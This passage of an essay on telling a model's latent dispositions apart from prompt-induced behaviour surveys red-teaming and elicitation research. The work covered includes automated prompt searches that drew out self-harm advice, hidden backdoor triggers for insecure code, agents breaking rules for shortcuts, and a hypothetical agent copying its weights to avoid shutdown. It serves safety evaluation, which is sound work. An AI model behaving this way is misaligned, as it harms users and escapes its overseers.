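The largest models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human pattern 64 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance. Newer models may be more consistent. The human pattern may also be the wrong standard. A model that reliably described itself as agreeable and reliably stood up to users would have two robust dispositions that rarely go together in people.

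Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied the advice models give. They rewrote questionnaire statements as general policies, such as advising someone who is upset with another person to imagine that person's point of view. From 155 of these policies they made 2,262 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. They instructed the models to recommend a single action, let them reply in their own words, and used another model to sort the replies. In one scenario, a user sees a cheap trip to Iceland in a sale that ends in five minutes but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking.

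The researchers ran each scenario 20 times on each of 25 models. Each model nearly always gave the same advice when a scenario was repeated, with average agreement above 91 percent even in scenarios where people were evenly divided. But the models' self-ratings predicted their advice poorly. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people disagreed.

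This answers the worry that models are simply erratic. But the 91 percent comes from repeating the same scenarios, so it shows only that chance has little effect on the advice in each one. The character of the advice could still vary across scenarios. For example, a model might always recommend haste when asked about holidays and caution when asked about jobs. Models from different families also tended to give the same advice as one another, which suggests that many of these tendencies are not peculiar to any one model.

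The two studies are stronger evidence against using a model's self-description to predict its behavior than against models having robust dispositions. For the neutral transcript, they suggest testing separately whether the model writes "I do not want to be shut down" across many plain questions and whether it does anything to avoid being shut down. A positive result in the first test would not reliably predict the result of the second.

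### How much of the behavior comes from the persona

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how far a model's tendencies persist when its instructions change. They paired each of five models with each of five sets of instructions (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), for 25 pairings in total. Each pairing responded to scenarios and also judged which of two other responses was kinder, without being told their source. The researchers then calculated a kindness score for each pairing, giving more weight to the judgments of pairings that scored well.

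The persona explained 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21 percent. Chang and his co-authors conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts. A skeptic could take the same numbers as evidence that a model's kindness depends mostly on its instructions.

The calculation behind these figures divides the variance of the score T into two parts:

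Var(T) = E[Var(T | model)] + Var(E[T | model])

The last term measures how much the models' average scores differ. The other term measures how much each model's scores vary as the persona changes, and the researchers attribute all of that variation to the persona, which can be misleading. Suppose Model A scores 6 with one persona and 8 with another, while Model B scores 4 and 2. The models' averages are 7 and 3, so the model explains 80 percent of the variance, and the researchers would attribute the other 20 percent to the persona. But each persona has the same average score, 5. The 20 percent comes entirely from the models reacting in opposite ways to the same change of persona, and how a model reacts to a persona is arguably a fact about the model. The 21 percent in the real experiment may therefore understate how much depends on the model.

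The percentages also depend on which personas the researchers chose. All five were fairly benign. Adding a cruel one would probably have spread out the scores within each model and reduced the model's share, while using five similar personas would probably have increased it. The choice of scenarios matters too. In a separate comparison of five models without assigned personas, Grok 4 ranked fourth for kindness on questions from a Reddit forum but second on messages volunteers had written to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both and on a set of moral dilemmas, so its lead was more robust than Grok's position.

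The personas that models fail to maintain are also evidence of a disposition. Reusens and colleagues found that models played agreeable and conscientious people more consistently than antagonistic and careless ones. The models tended toward socially desirable behavior even when the prompt called for the opposite, which is better evidence of a disposition in the weights than good behavior under neutral instructions.

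### Rare triggers and if-then patterns

Some real dispositions hardly ever show. A person can be allergic to penicillin without ever taking it. Likewise, training could make a model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. If the phrase appears in one chat in a million, the average rate of this behavior is at most about one in a million. A tester who samples 100,000 ordinary chats has roughly a 90 percent chance of never seeing the phrase. It would be strange to say that the model lacks the disposition, or that the first user to type the phrase created it.

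Averages are not designed to find such cases. Chang and colleagues describe their method as a measure of average behavior and contrast it with safety research that searches for rare but catastrophic failures, though they think both are necessary. But using both does not settle how someone who defines a disposition as robustness should count the rare failures.

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. Situationists doubt that personality traits explain much of what people do, because small features of a situation seem to have large effects. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some critics question the experiments. Others revise the idea of character so that a trait can include sensitivity to situations.

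The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that the stable thing about a person is a pattern of if-then responses. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), a person might become anxious under stress and outgoing in company. Averaging over both situations would make this person look moderately anxious and moderately outgoing, hiding what is most predictable about them. In their theory, the pattern is stable because the person has lasting goals, values and expectations, and different situations activate different ones. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) concludes that a single situation shows only one part of the pattern.

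The theory also affects how we should interpret the 79 percent. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), most of the variation in people's trait-related behavior occurs within the same person from one moment to the next. A later theory therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. If people can vary this much and still have personalities, large variation within a model doesn't show that it has no dispositions. The comparison is loose, because telling a model to be a Taoist is a much stronger intervention than an ordinary change of situation. The paper also cites a finding that models with assigned personas don't change with context the way people do, so their personas may lack the if-then patterns that would make the comparison a good one.

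The model in the first example writes the sentence in 2 percent of ordinary chats and 70 percent of long emotional ones. This if-then pattern stays the same whether the overall rate is 2.7 percent or 36 percent. The response to the hidden trigger is also a very robust disposition on this view, since the model nearly always writes insecure code if the phrase appears. We no longer need to know how common the triggering situation is to say that the disposition exists, although we still need to know this to predict how often it will cause trouble.

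But the "if" could be as specific as we like, even the exact text of the forty turns. Any output at all would then reveal some disposition, which would bring back the argument that the distinction is empty.

A reasonable restriction is that the condition must cover many different texts and predict the model's behavior in new ones. Suppose testers read the forty-turn transcript and propose the condition "if the user treats the model as something with preferences of its own". They could ask a hundred people who haven't seen the transcript to write new conversations that fit the condition. If the model writes the sentence in about 70 percent of them, the transcript revealed a general pattern. If the sentence appears only after the original forty turns, something particular to that text caused it, and the proposed pattern doesn't exist. A hidden trigger phrase passes this test easily because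 it works in many different texts.

Even if the forty-turn pattern passes, the transcript shows only how the model responds to a certain kind of conversation. It gives no reason to think that the model fears shutdown in ordinary chats without usually expressing it. To support that claim, testers would need evidence from conversations in which nobody had treated the model as something with preferences.

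### Disturbing a state and letting it go

The tests so far compare different contexts. Another approach is to push a system out of its usual state and see whether it returns. The philosophical paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes such a test to distinguish a stable disposition from a temporarily forced response, but does not report an experiment.

In Zare's test, researchers alter a network's internal activity for a sustained period and then stop. Any system tends to drift back when a disturbance ends, so a return to normal shows nothing by itself. The researchers therefore measure recovery across several comparable contexts, none of which repeats the prompt or reward signal that originally produced the behavior. They also test a control system that behaved identically beforehand but for a different reason, such as a prompt instead of training. If both systems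 recover in the same way, the test has failed to distinguish them.

Chang and colleagues measured how loving a small Llama model's responses were, on a scale where the unmodified model scored 1426. The model scored 1579 with a description of loving behavior in its prompt, and a version trained on the same description scored 1573. Testers who saw only the responses would have trouble telling these two versions apart. If they removed the prompt, the first would revert to the unmodified model, while the trained version would presumably stay loving.

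Removing the prompt shows that the trained version's disposition belongs to the weights, while the prompted version's belongs to the weights together with a context. Someone who attributes the disposition to the conversation could object that removing the prompt destroys what is being tested. By analogy, a frozen rubber ball really is brittle, even though it stops being brittle when it thaws.

A second difficulty is that a language model has no continuing state, as a marble does. Its weights stay fixed, and it computes each token in one direction, from input to output. Zare therefore grants that talk of current models returning to a stable state is largely figurative. The text, however, does carry over from one turn to the next. If researchers steer a model toward fear for ten turns and then stop, its frightened replies remain in the context and make more of them likely. If the model returned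 to composure despite those replies, that would be informative, because its new replies would depart from the pattern in its context.

A version of the test can be run on the forty-turn transcript without access to the network's internals. After the model writes "I do not want to be shut down", the user could spend ten turns on tax law and then ask about shutdown again, repeating this in many copies of the conversation. If the model usually answers calmly, its fear was probably a passing effect of the earlier turns. If the fear usually comes back, the conversation has acquired a lasting disposition. Neither result would show whether the weights had a general tendency to be afraid, because the forty turns would still be in the context.

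There may also be more than one stable state. A model's replies could be composed at the start of a conversation and return to composure after small disturbances, but past some point keep returning to fear. Each state would withstand mild disturbances but not strong ones. Researchers would then have to decide how strong a disturbance a disposition should withstand, just as they have to decide which contexts count toward its robustness. Zare also warns that a disposition isn't good just because it recovers, since a bad one can be at least as stable.

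## Latent disposition as reachability by some prompt

A behavior that almost never appears in ordinary chats may still be easy to produce for anyone who knows the right prompt. One could say that this is enough, and that a model has a latent disposition if some prompt brings the behavior out. To make this exact, let C be the set of contexts that a prompter can supply within a stated budget, such as a maximum length, and let q be a probability. The behavior is reachable within that budget if

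P(behavior | c) ≥ q for at least one context c in C

Without the threshold q, nearly every sentence would count as reachable. The definition resembles Vetter's view that dispositions are possibilities. Reachability depends on the highest probability in C, whereas robustness depends on the average. An average can't exceed the maximum, so a behavior that appears in 5 percent of replies across C is reachable at q = 5 percent. But a reachable behavior can be rare on average, since it might be certain after one prompt and absent after every other.

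### Prompting as a control problem

Engineers use control theory, the field behind autopilots and cruise control, to work out which states a system can reach with the inputs they can apply. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models. In their setup, the model continues a fixed text x₀, and the prompter may put up to k tokens before that text. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output that at least one such prompt produces.

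The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, which removes chance. A target token was therefore reachable if some prompt made it the most probable one. They call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction ε of the targets are unreachable.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports tests of Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on text from Wikipedia. Search programs looked for a prompt that would make the model produce a single target token, trying very short prompts first and then longer ones, up to ten tokens.

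| Target token | Share reachable with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the likeliest to the least likely | 46% in Falcon-7b |

In the last test, the length of prompt needed had little to do with how likely the token had been beforehand. Sometimes four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. An output can therefore be easy to reach even if it was improbable before the prompt, at least when the output is a single token. This may not hold for behaviors, since making a model's next word "no" doesn't make it disagree for the rest of a conversation. The models tested were also small by today's standards.

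The 46 percent is also only a lower bound, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. To prove that an output is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues analyzed self-attention, the part of a network that passes information between tokens. They split a layer's output into a part due to the fixed text and a part due to the prompt. If the first part points away from the target by more than k × γ, where γ depends on the weights and the fixed text, no prompt of k tokens can produce the target. The theorem therefore rules out less as prompts get longer, and it covers one layer rather than a whole network. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a later survey, describes the same gap between the lower bound that successful prompts set on the reachable set and the upper bound that theory sets for self-attention.

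Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the approach to whole replies and to conversations of several turns. They draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and ignore any outcome with a probability below some floor p. If there are N possible outcomes, they need

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples to be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, of having seen every outcome above the floor. With two outcomes (safe and unsafe), a floor of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 368 conversations. If none of the 368 is unsafe, the tester can conclude that unsafe replies are below the floor for those prompts.

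In one experiment, researchers asked three small models for stories at various levels of formality and gave feedback for up to five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range of formality from at least 90 percent of the opening texts. With five examples, two of the three could. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels, so the failures were due to the kinds of prompt they allowed. They warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of prompts.

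### "Repeat after me"

If C contains every possible prompt, it contains "Repeat after me: I do not want to be shut down." A model that complies is only copying, since it would repeat the opposite sentence just as readily. But under the bare definition, it has a latent disposition to write both sentences and nearly every other sentence of reasonable length. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the prompter writes the output in the model's place, but they still allow a prompt that quotes the output and asks for a copy.

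This definition doesn't distinguish between models that behave differently. Suppose one assistant says "I'm afraid of being shut down" in half of all chats, and a second never says it except when asked to repeat it. For both models, some prompt produces the sentence with a probability near one. We would learn more from a model that refused to write the sentence even when a user dictated it, because that would be unusual.

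The objection is weaker for capabilities, which are what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. If some prompt gets a model to prove a difficult theorem, and the prompt doesn't contain the proof, then the model can prove the theorem, even if a thousand other prompts failed. But sounding afraid after one prompt doesn't seem to be enough for a model to count as fearing being shut down.

### Restricting the prompts

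Limiting the prompt's length doesn't answer the objection. "Repeat: I do not want to be shut down" is about as long as "What can you tell me about yourself?", so a limit strict enough to exclude the first would exclude most real questions. It would also exclude the forty-turn transcript, in which the user never asked for the sentence.

Prompt length matters when the target is one exact, long reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens and about 10^470 replies of a hundred tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt produces one reply, so ten-token prompts can produce almost none of those replies. But a behavior such as objecting to shutdown includes an enormous number of replies, and a prompter needs to elicit only one. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also implies that a prompt of a few sentences can overcome a tiny prior.

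A ban on stating or describing the behavior is more promising. It excludes "repeat after me" and the frightened-robot transcript, in which the user describes the fear. But a prompt can hint at a behavior without describing it. Suppose a user asks for the last scene of a film in which a crew disconnects the ship's computer. The request doesn't mention fear or pleading, but anyone who has seen such a film knows what the computer is likely to say. A ban strict enough to cover hints would have to exclude this prompt, and perhaps also the forty turns about preferences.

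Some behaviors easily satisfy the ban. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) report in *WeirdChat* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The prompt didn't mention Russian or Russia, so the Russian must have come from the weights, though the researchers don't know why it happened.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a test of AI agents that follows a similar rule. The agents worked on realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help, and the instructions did little to encourage breaking it. Violations were rare overall and concentrated in certain conditions. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, increased violations more than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's survival. These agents weren't following a description of bad behavior, but a task that can't succeed without breaking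 a rule still hints at the violation, and banning certain words doesn't remove that hint.

Restricting C to prompts that ordinary users write would exclude strings of odd tokens that nobody types. *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes how the lab trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior. The agents' search relied on a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a written description. The agents found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

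The lab's later catalog, WeirdChat, contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. Each behavior follows a single user message. The researchers searched by gradually altering prompts to make a behavior more likely and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. Another model judged the replies using a list of yes-or-no questions, which the researchers revised until its answers consistently matched a person's. If the questions are loosely worded, an automated search will turn up replies that meet the wording but don't show the intended behavior. For example, an early version of the self-harm test counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match.

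Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many replies to similar prompts to estimate how often each pattern appeared. Some behaviors appeared in 1 percent of replies and others consistently. These rates are P(behavior | c) for prompts that a search had already selected, so they don't measure how often users will see the behavior. Even a prompt that looks ordinary may be one that no user ever sends. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also trained models to write readable prompts that elicit chosen behaviors, with high success rates, so requiring only that a prompt be readable is a weak restriction.

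If "ordinary" is to mean more than how a prompt looks, it has to involve how often users send such prompts. Suppose that the prompts that produce a behavior make up a share d of real use, and that each produces it with probability at least q. The robustness of the behavior across real use is then

R ≥ d × q

If d is 1 in 100,000 and q is one half, R is at least 1 in 200,000. Most people would call a tendency robust only at a far higher value of R, but the quantity is the same, and calculating it requires the same distribution over contexts. Reachability limited to ordinary prompts is therefore a very lenient form of robustness.

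A stricter test requires the behavior to appear across many unrelated prompts. A model that answers the lifeboat question in Russian would count as disposed to answer in Russian only if it also did so when asked about taxes and gardening. Bloom, a testing tool from Anthropic, works roughly this way. It generates many different scenarios and reports the proportion of runs in which a behavior scores above some threshold. That proportion estimates how robust the behavior is across those scenarios.

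A disposition can also be defined over a category of prompts, as a compromise between one prompt and a fixed range. Anthropic observes that fixed tests use too few prompts to catch rare failures, while prompts optimized against a model tend to be too specific to turn up in real use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for categories of ordinary queries in which many of the model's replies violate its intended character. As with reachability, finding one is enough, but the behavior must be common within that category. This standard is close to the if-then patterns that psychologists use to describe people, and it would classify the lifeboat case sensibly. If most questions about moral dilemmas led to a Russian reply, the model would have a disposition to answer such questions in Russian.

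### Forecasting rare behaviors from small samples

Evaluations usually involve hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample of queries how a model would behave on a much larger one. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows a given behavior. A query whose one sampled reply was harmless can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

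Their main quantity is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n randomly drawn queries. It connects robustness with reachability. When n is 1, its average is R. As n grows, it approaches the highest probability of any query in the range, and reachability means that this highest probability exceeds q.

The researchers give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p for the highest-scoring query by the same factor, such as two thirds (an invented figure).

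| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester with 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could still forecast that a million queries will include one on which the model fails about 6 or 7 percent of the time.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models of the time, they made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average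 error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

A second experiment is closer to the shutdown example. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself and copying itself elsewhere. For example, it might have to choose whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made that answer more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended situations.

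These forecasts assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Attackers who learn from their failures and users who find new uses for a model both break that assumption. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample, far fewer than the billions in real use.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. They estimated how often random prompts of about 40 tokens lead to replies longer than 20,000 tokens. For one Nemotron model, the top tenth of 1,000 prompts led to replies of at least 637 tokens. The researchers varied those prompts to find more that met this threshold, and the top tenth of the new set led to replies of at least 1,267 tokens. After another round, 93 percent of the prompts led to replies longer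 than 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 gives an estimate of about 0.9 percent, from 2,800 replies. The method agreed closely with direct sampling in the four configurations where they tried both, but they did not check much smaller probabilities this way.

Eshra and colleagues built their random prompts from another model's representation of its vocabulary. When they used the Nemotron model's own vocabulary, the estimate rose from 0.9 percent to 54.5 percent. Across their tests, such changes shifted the results by up to two orders of magnitude. They conclude that the failure rate they measure is not a property of the model alone, because changing the distribution of prompts changes the quantity being measured. Better estimation makes it practical to measure very low robustness, but someone still has to choose the contexts.

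### When one occurrence is enough

For some harms, the average over contexts is the wrong thing to measure. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a method of getting around a model's safeguards might fail thousands of times in testing and then work after a million attempts in real use. If each of a million queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is

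1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

No single query is dangerous here, and Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the overall risk was high even when every individual risk was low. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. Once someone finds a prompt that works, they can reuse and publish it, so its earlier rarity no longer protects anyone, and the harm to a victim is the same whether the prompt revealed the behavior or created it.

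The right restrictions on C still depend on the harm. If the danger is that a model will give out instructions for making a poison, a prompt that already contains the instructions adds little, so it makes sense to exclude "repeat after me". If the danger is that an agent will delete a company's files, a web page that tells it to delete them can still cause the loss, so excluding prompts that state the behavior would leave out a case the company needs to worry about. The budget should reflect the effort an attacker could put in, which may be months of automated searching.

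Reachability is also much easier to establish than to rule out, because a search may miss the right prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that optimization can also find behaviors too rare to occur in practice, which matters if the concern is accidents rather than attacks.

Safety testers can search for a single disastrous prompt without claiming that the model tends toward disaster, just as engineers look for loads that would bring down a bridge without thinking the bridge is fragile. An agent that copied its weights to another server to avoid being shut down might need to do so only once to cause serious harm. By contrast, the sentence "I do not want to be shut down" does little harm if it appears once in a million chats, and we learn almost nothing about the model from the fact that some prompt produces it.

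## Measuring how much the prompt supplies

A fourth proposal treats a behavior as revealed to the extent that the model supplied the information in it, and as created to the extent that the prompter did. For example, a prompter who dictates a sentence word for word supplies more of its information than one who asks an open question that the sentence answers.

The proposal needs a way to measure information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and specifying an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one with a chance of 1 in a million takes about 20. The number of bits needed to specify something is its description length. This depends on what the receiver already expects. Someone who knows a song by heart needs only its title, while a stranger needs every word. (The log odds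 in the section on prior probability used natural logarithms, and dividing them by 0.69 converts them to bits.)

### Text that a short prompt brings out

The idea already has a use in arguments about copyright. If a model prints a page of a novel, the publisher will want to know whether the page was stored in the weights or the user fed it in. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a passage from the training text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the passage makes the model reproduce it exactly. Their measure is

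compression ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

where the model always picks its most likely next token. If the ratio is above 1, they argue, the passage must be stored in the weights somehow, because the prompt was too short to contain it.

They rejected the older criteria because each had a problem. One counts a passage as memorized if the model can complete it from its opening words, but a developer can defeat this test by making the model get the exact wording wrong. Another accepts any prompt that produces the passage, including one that quotes it in full. This criterion is reachability, and limiting the prompt's length fixes the problem here because the target is one exact string. A more direct test would retrain the model without the passage and measure how much worse it predicts the missing text, but retraining a large model for every disputed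 passage would cost far too much.

To find short prompts, the researchers wrote a program that starts with five random tokens and repeatedly adjusts them. If it finds a prompt that works, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. They ran it on Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data. The program found prompts shorter than the text itself for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some sentences from Wikipedia, mostly stock sentences that appear all over the internet. It found none for random strings of tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

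The result for random strings is almost mathematically certain, because there are far too few short prompts to produce more than a tiny share of longer strings. The news sentences are a better test because they resemble the model's training text. The search could have missed a short prompt for some of them, though a second search method gave the same overall pattern.

A short prompt can also make a model recite text that it has been told to withhold. Schwarzschild and his co-authors asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and found two extra tokens that made it give one particular line about imperfection and madness. When they added a system prompt telling it not to give famous quotes, it refused. But about the same number of extra tokens still produced the quote, so the system prompt had not removed it from the model.

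Training a model to forget can have a similar result. In one experiment, researchers taught a small model 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 percent of them. After 16 training steps, it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still brought out a considerable share. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Their prompts pressed the model to answer but contained nothing about what the answer was, so any correct answers must have come from the model. With these prompts, the original model gave 57 percent of the correct answers, and the version trained to forget gave 50 percent.

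The measure is less exact than it looks. In the test with the famous quote, the count left out the request for a quote, which presumably helped, and one of the two extra tokens it did include was "imper", the start of the quote's first word. The compression ratio also depends on whether it is calculated in tokens or bits. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so a prompt of five gibberish tokens carries 78. If a good model needs about 4 bits for each token of ordinary prose it has never seen, 78 bits would be enough to specify about 20 tokens of it. A 20-token quotation produced by that prompt would have a compression ratio of 4 in tokens and about 1 in bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose tokens partly because a court would find them easier to understand and partly because a developer can manipulate a model's probabilities without changing what it writes.

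### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Two models might fail the same arithmetic test, one because it can't multiply and the other because it can but fails to identify the task as multiplication. If both pass after further training on examples, the training taught the first model a skill and elicited one that the second already had, even though their scores before and after could be identical.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to tell the two apart by how much information training puts into the weights. In its example, Alice and Bob have the same model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time. Each answer takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the current model gives it, so an answer with a probability near 1 takes almost no bits. After each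 answer, both train their copies of the model on it in the same way, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model without her sending him any weights.

Some of what she sent was detail that even the trained model can't predict. Subtracting this gives the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits the model needs for answer i just before it is trained on that answer, and L is the average number of bits the final model needs for an answer to a new question. The EDL is therefore the total number of extra bits the model needed during training, compared with what the final model would need on average for the same number of new answers.

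Suppose one model needs 0.9 bits more than its final version on the first example, 0.1 more on the second, and no extra bits after that. Its EDL is 1 bit. A second model also starts 0.9 bits worse than its final version, but the gap closes evenly over 1,000 examples. The average gap is 0.45 bits, so its EDL is about 450 bits. A test before training would have shown no difference between the two models. The first model's low EDL suggests that training elicited a skill, while the second's high EDL suggests that training taught one.

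One bit can be enough to bring out an ability, even though it seems far too little to contain one, because the prompt may only need to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Donoway and her co-authors point out that someone could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which sort of reply the questioner wants. Picking out one of eight skills takes 3 bits, however complicated the skills are.

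The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports that this happens in real models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a missing skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. With elicitation, the information gained per token fell as the training set grew, because the first examples supplied most of it. With teaching, it rose at first, probably because a model can't generalize until it has seen enough of the skill's pieces.

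The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled whether the model already had a relevant skill. They taught it a skill such as multiplication before training it on the target task. This reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of elicitation. In another check, the researchers shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn. The EDL fell nearly to zero, so it doesn't merely reflect the amount of training.

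An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limited the information differently, by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. If each weight takes 32 bits to store, 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. It would be hard to teach a skill in so little text, so most of the skill was presumably in the other weights already. The number of bits doesn't measure the effort of finding the right values, which still required a training set and a computer. Similarly, the gibberish prompts for famous quotes were short but took hundreds of rounds of search to find.

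A low EDL doesn't always mean that the skill was latent. Donoway and her co-authors point out that a rule which applies to few inputs adds little to the total, because the final model is tested on all inputs. If training gave a model the rare trigger for insecure code from an earlier example, the EDL over ordinary inputs would be close to zero even though the behavior could be entirely new. Models also quickly learn the format of an answer, such as starting with "The answer is", which can look like elicitation of the skill itself, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer. The EDL also depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate can change the total for the same model and examples. Their analysis covers training on labeled examples but not yet reinforcement learning.

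### Counting the bits in a prompt

Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the EDL of fine-tuning doesn't apply to it directly. A simpler count compares the probability of a behavior before and after the prompt:

bits toward the behavior = log₂ (probability after the prompt / probability before it)

In an earlier example, forty turns about preferences raised the rate of the sentence about shutdown from 1 in 1,000 replies to 400 in 1,000. This reduced the description length of the behavior from about 10 bits to 1.3, so the turns supplied 8.6 bits toward it. Specifying a transcript of that length would take thousands of bits, but nearly all of them concern other things, such as the user's choice of words.

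Now suppose that the frightened-robot instruction raises the rate to 900 in every 1,000. It then supplies 9.8 bits, hardly more than the forty turns did, even though the user who gave the instruction described the fear outright and the user who wrote the forty turns never mentioned it. The count measures only how far a prompt moved the probability. By this measure, both users' prompts account for nearly all of the sentence's final probability, which seems right. But anyone who wants to know whether a model was following an instruction still has to read the prompt.

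In the neutral transcript, the question supplied nothing because the count starts from it. If the model writes the sentence in only 1 of every 1,000 replies to that question, the missing 10 bits came from the random draw, a third source of information alongside the prompter and the weights. Chance can also hide the prompter's contribution. A tester who asks the question 1,000 times and publishes the one reply that mentions shutdown has supplied about 10 bits by choosing it, but the published transcript looks the same as if the tester had asked once.

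### Choosing among continuations

Janus built a program called Loom for making such choices on a large scale. The user enters some text, and the program samples several continuations and displays them side by side. The user picks one, edits it if necessary, and asks for more continuations from that point. Loom saves everything in a tree, so the user can go back to an earlier passage and continue it differently. Reynolds and McDonell described an interface of this kind in their paper on multiverses, and developers still make them. One is *textile*, by deepfates, who points out that an ordinary chat window samples once and hides the other replies the model could have given.

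Janus wrote little of the text when using GPT-3 this way. Janus usually generated from a few to more than a hundred continuations, chose one, and branched again within a paragraph or so. Janus also tried to quantify how much this curation contributes. The contribution can be measured in bits. Choosing one of N continuations supplies at most log₂ N bits, so choosing one of 8 supplies up to 3 bits, and doing so 20 times supplies up to 60.

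If a model writes a passage with probability p, the chance that the passage appears among 8 samples is at most 8p. Choosing one of 8 samples at each of 20 steps therefore makes a particular series of 20 passages at most 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, times as likely as it would be without choosing. These 60 bits of selection can bring out a text that the model would ordinarily write with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁸.

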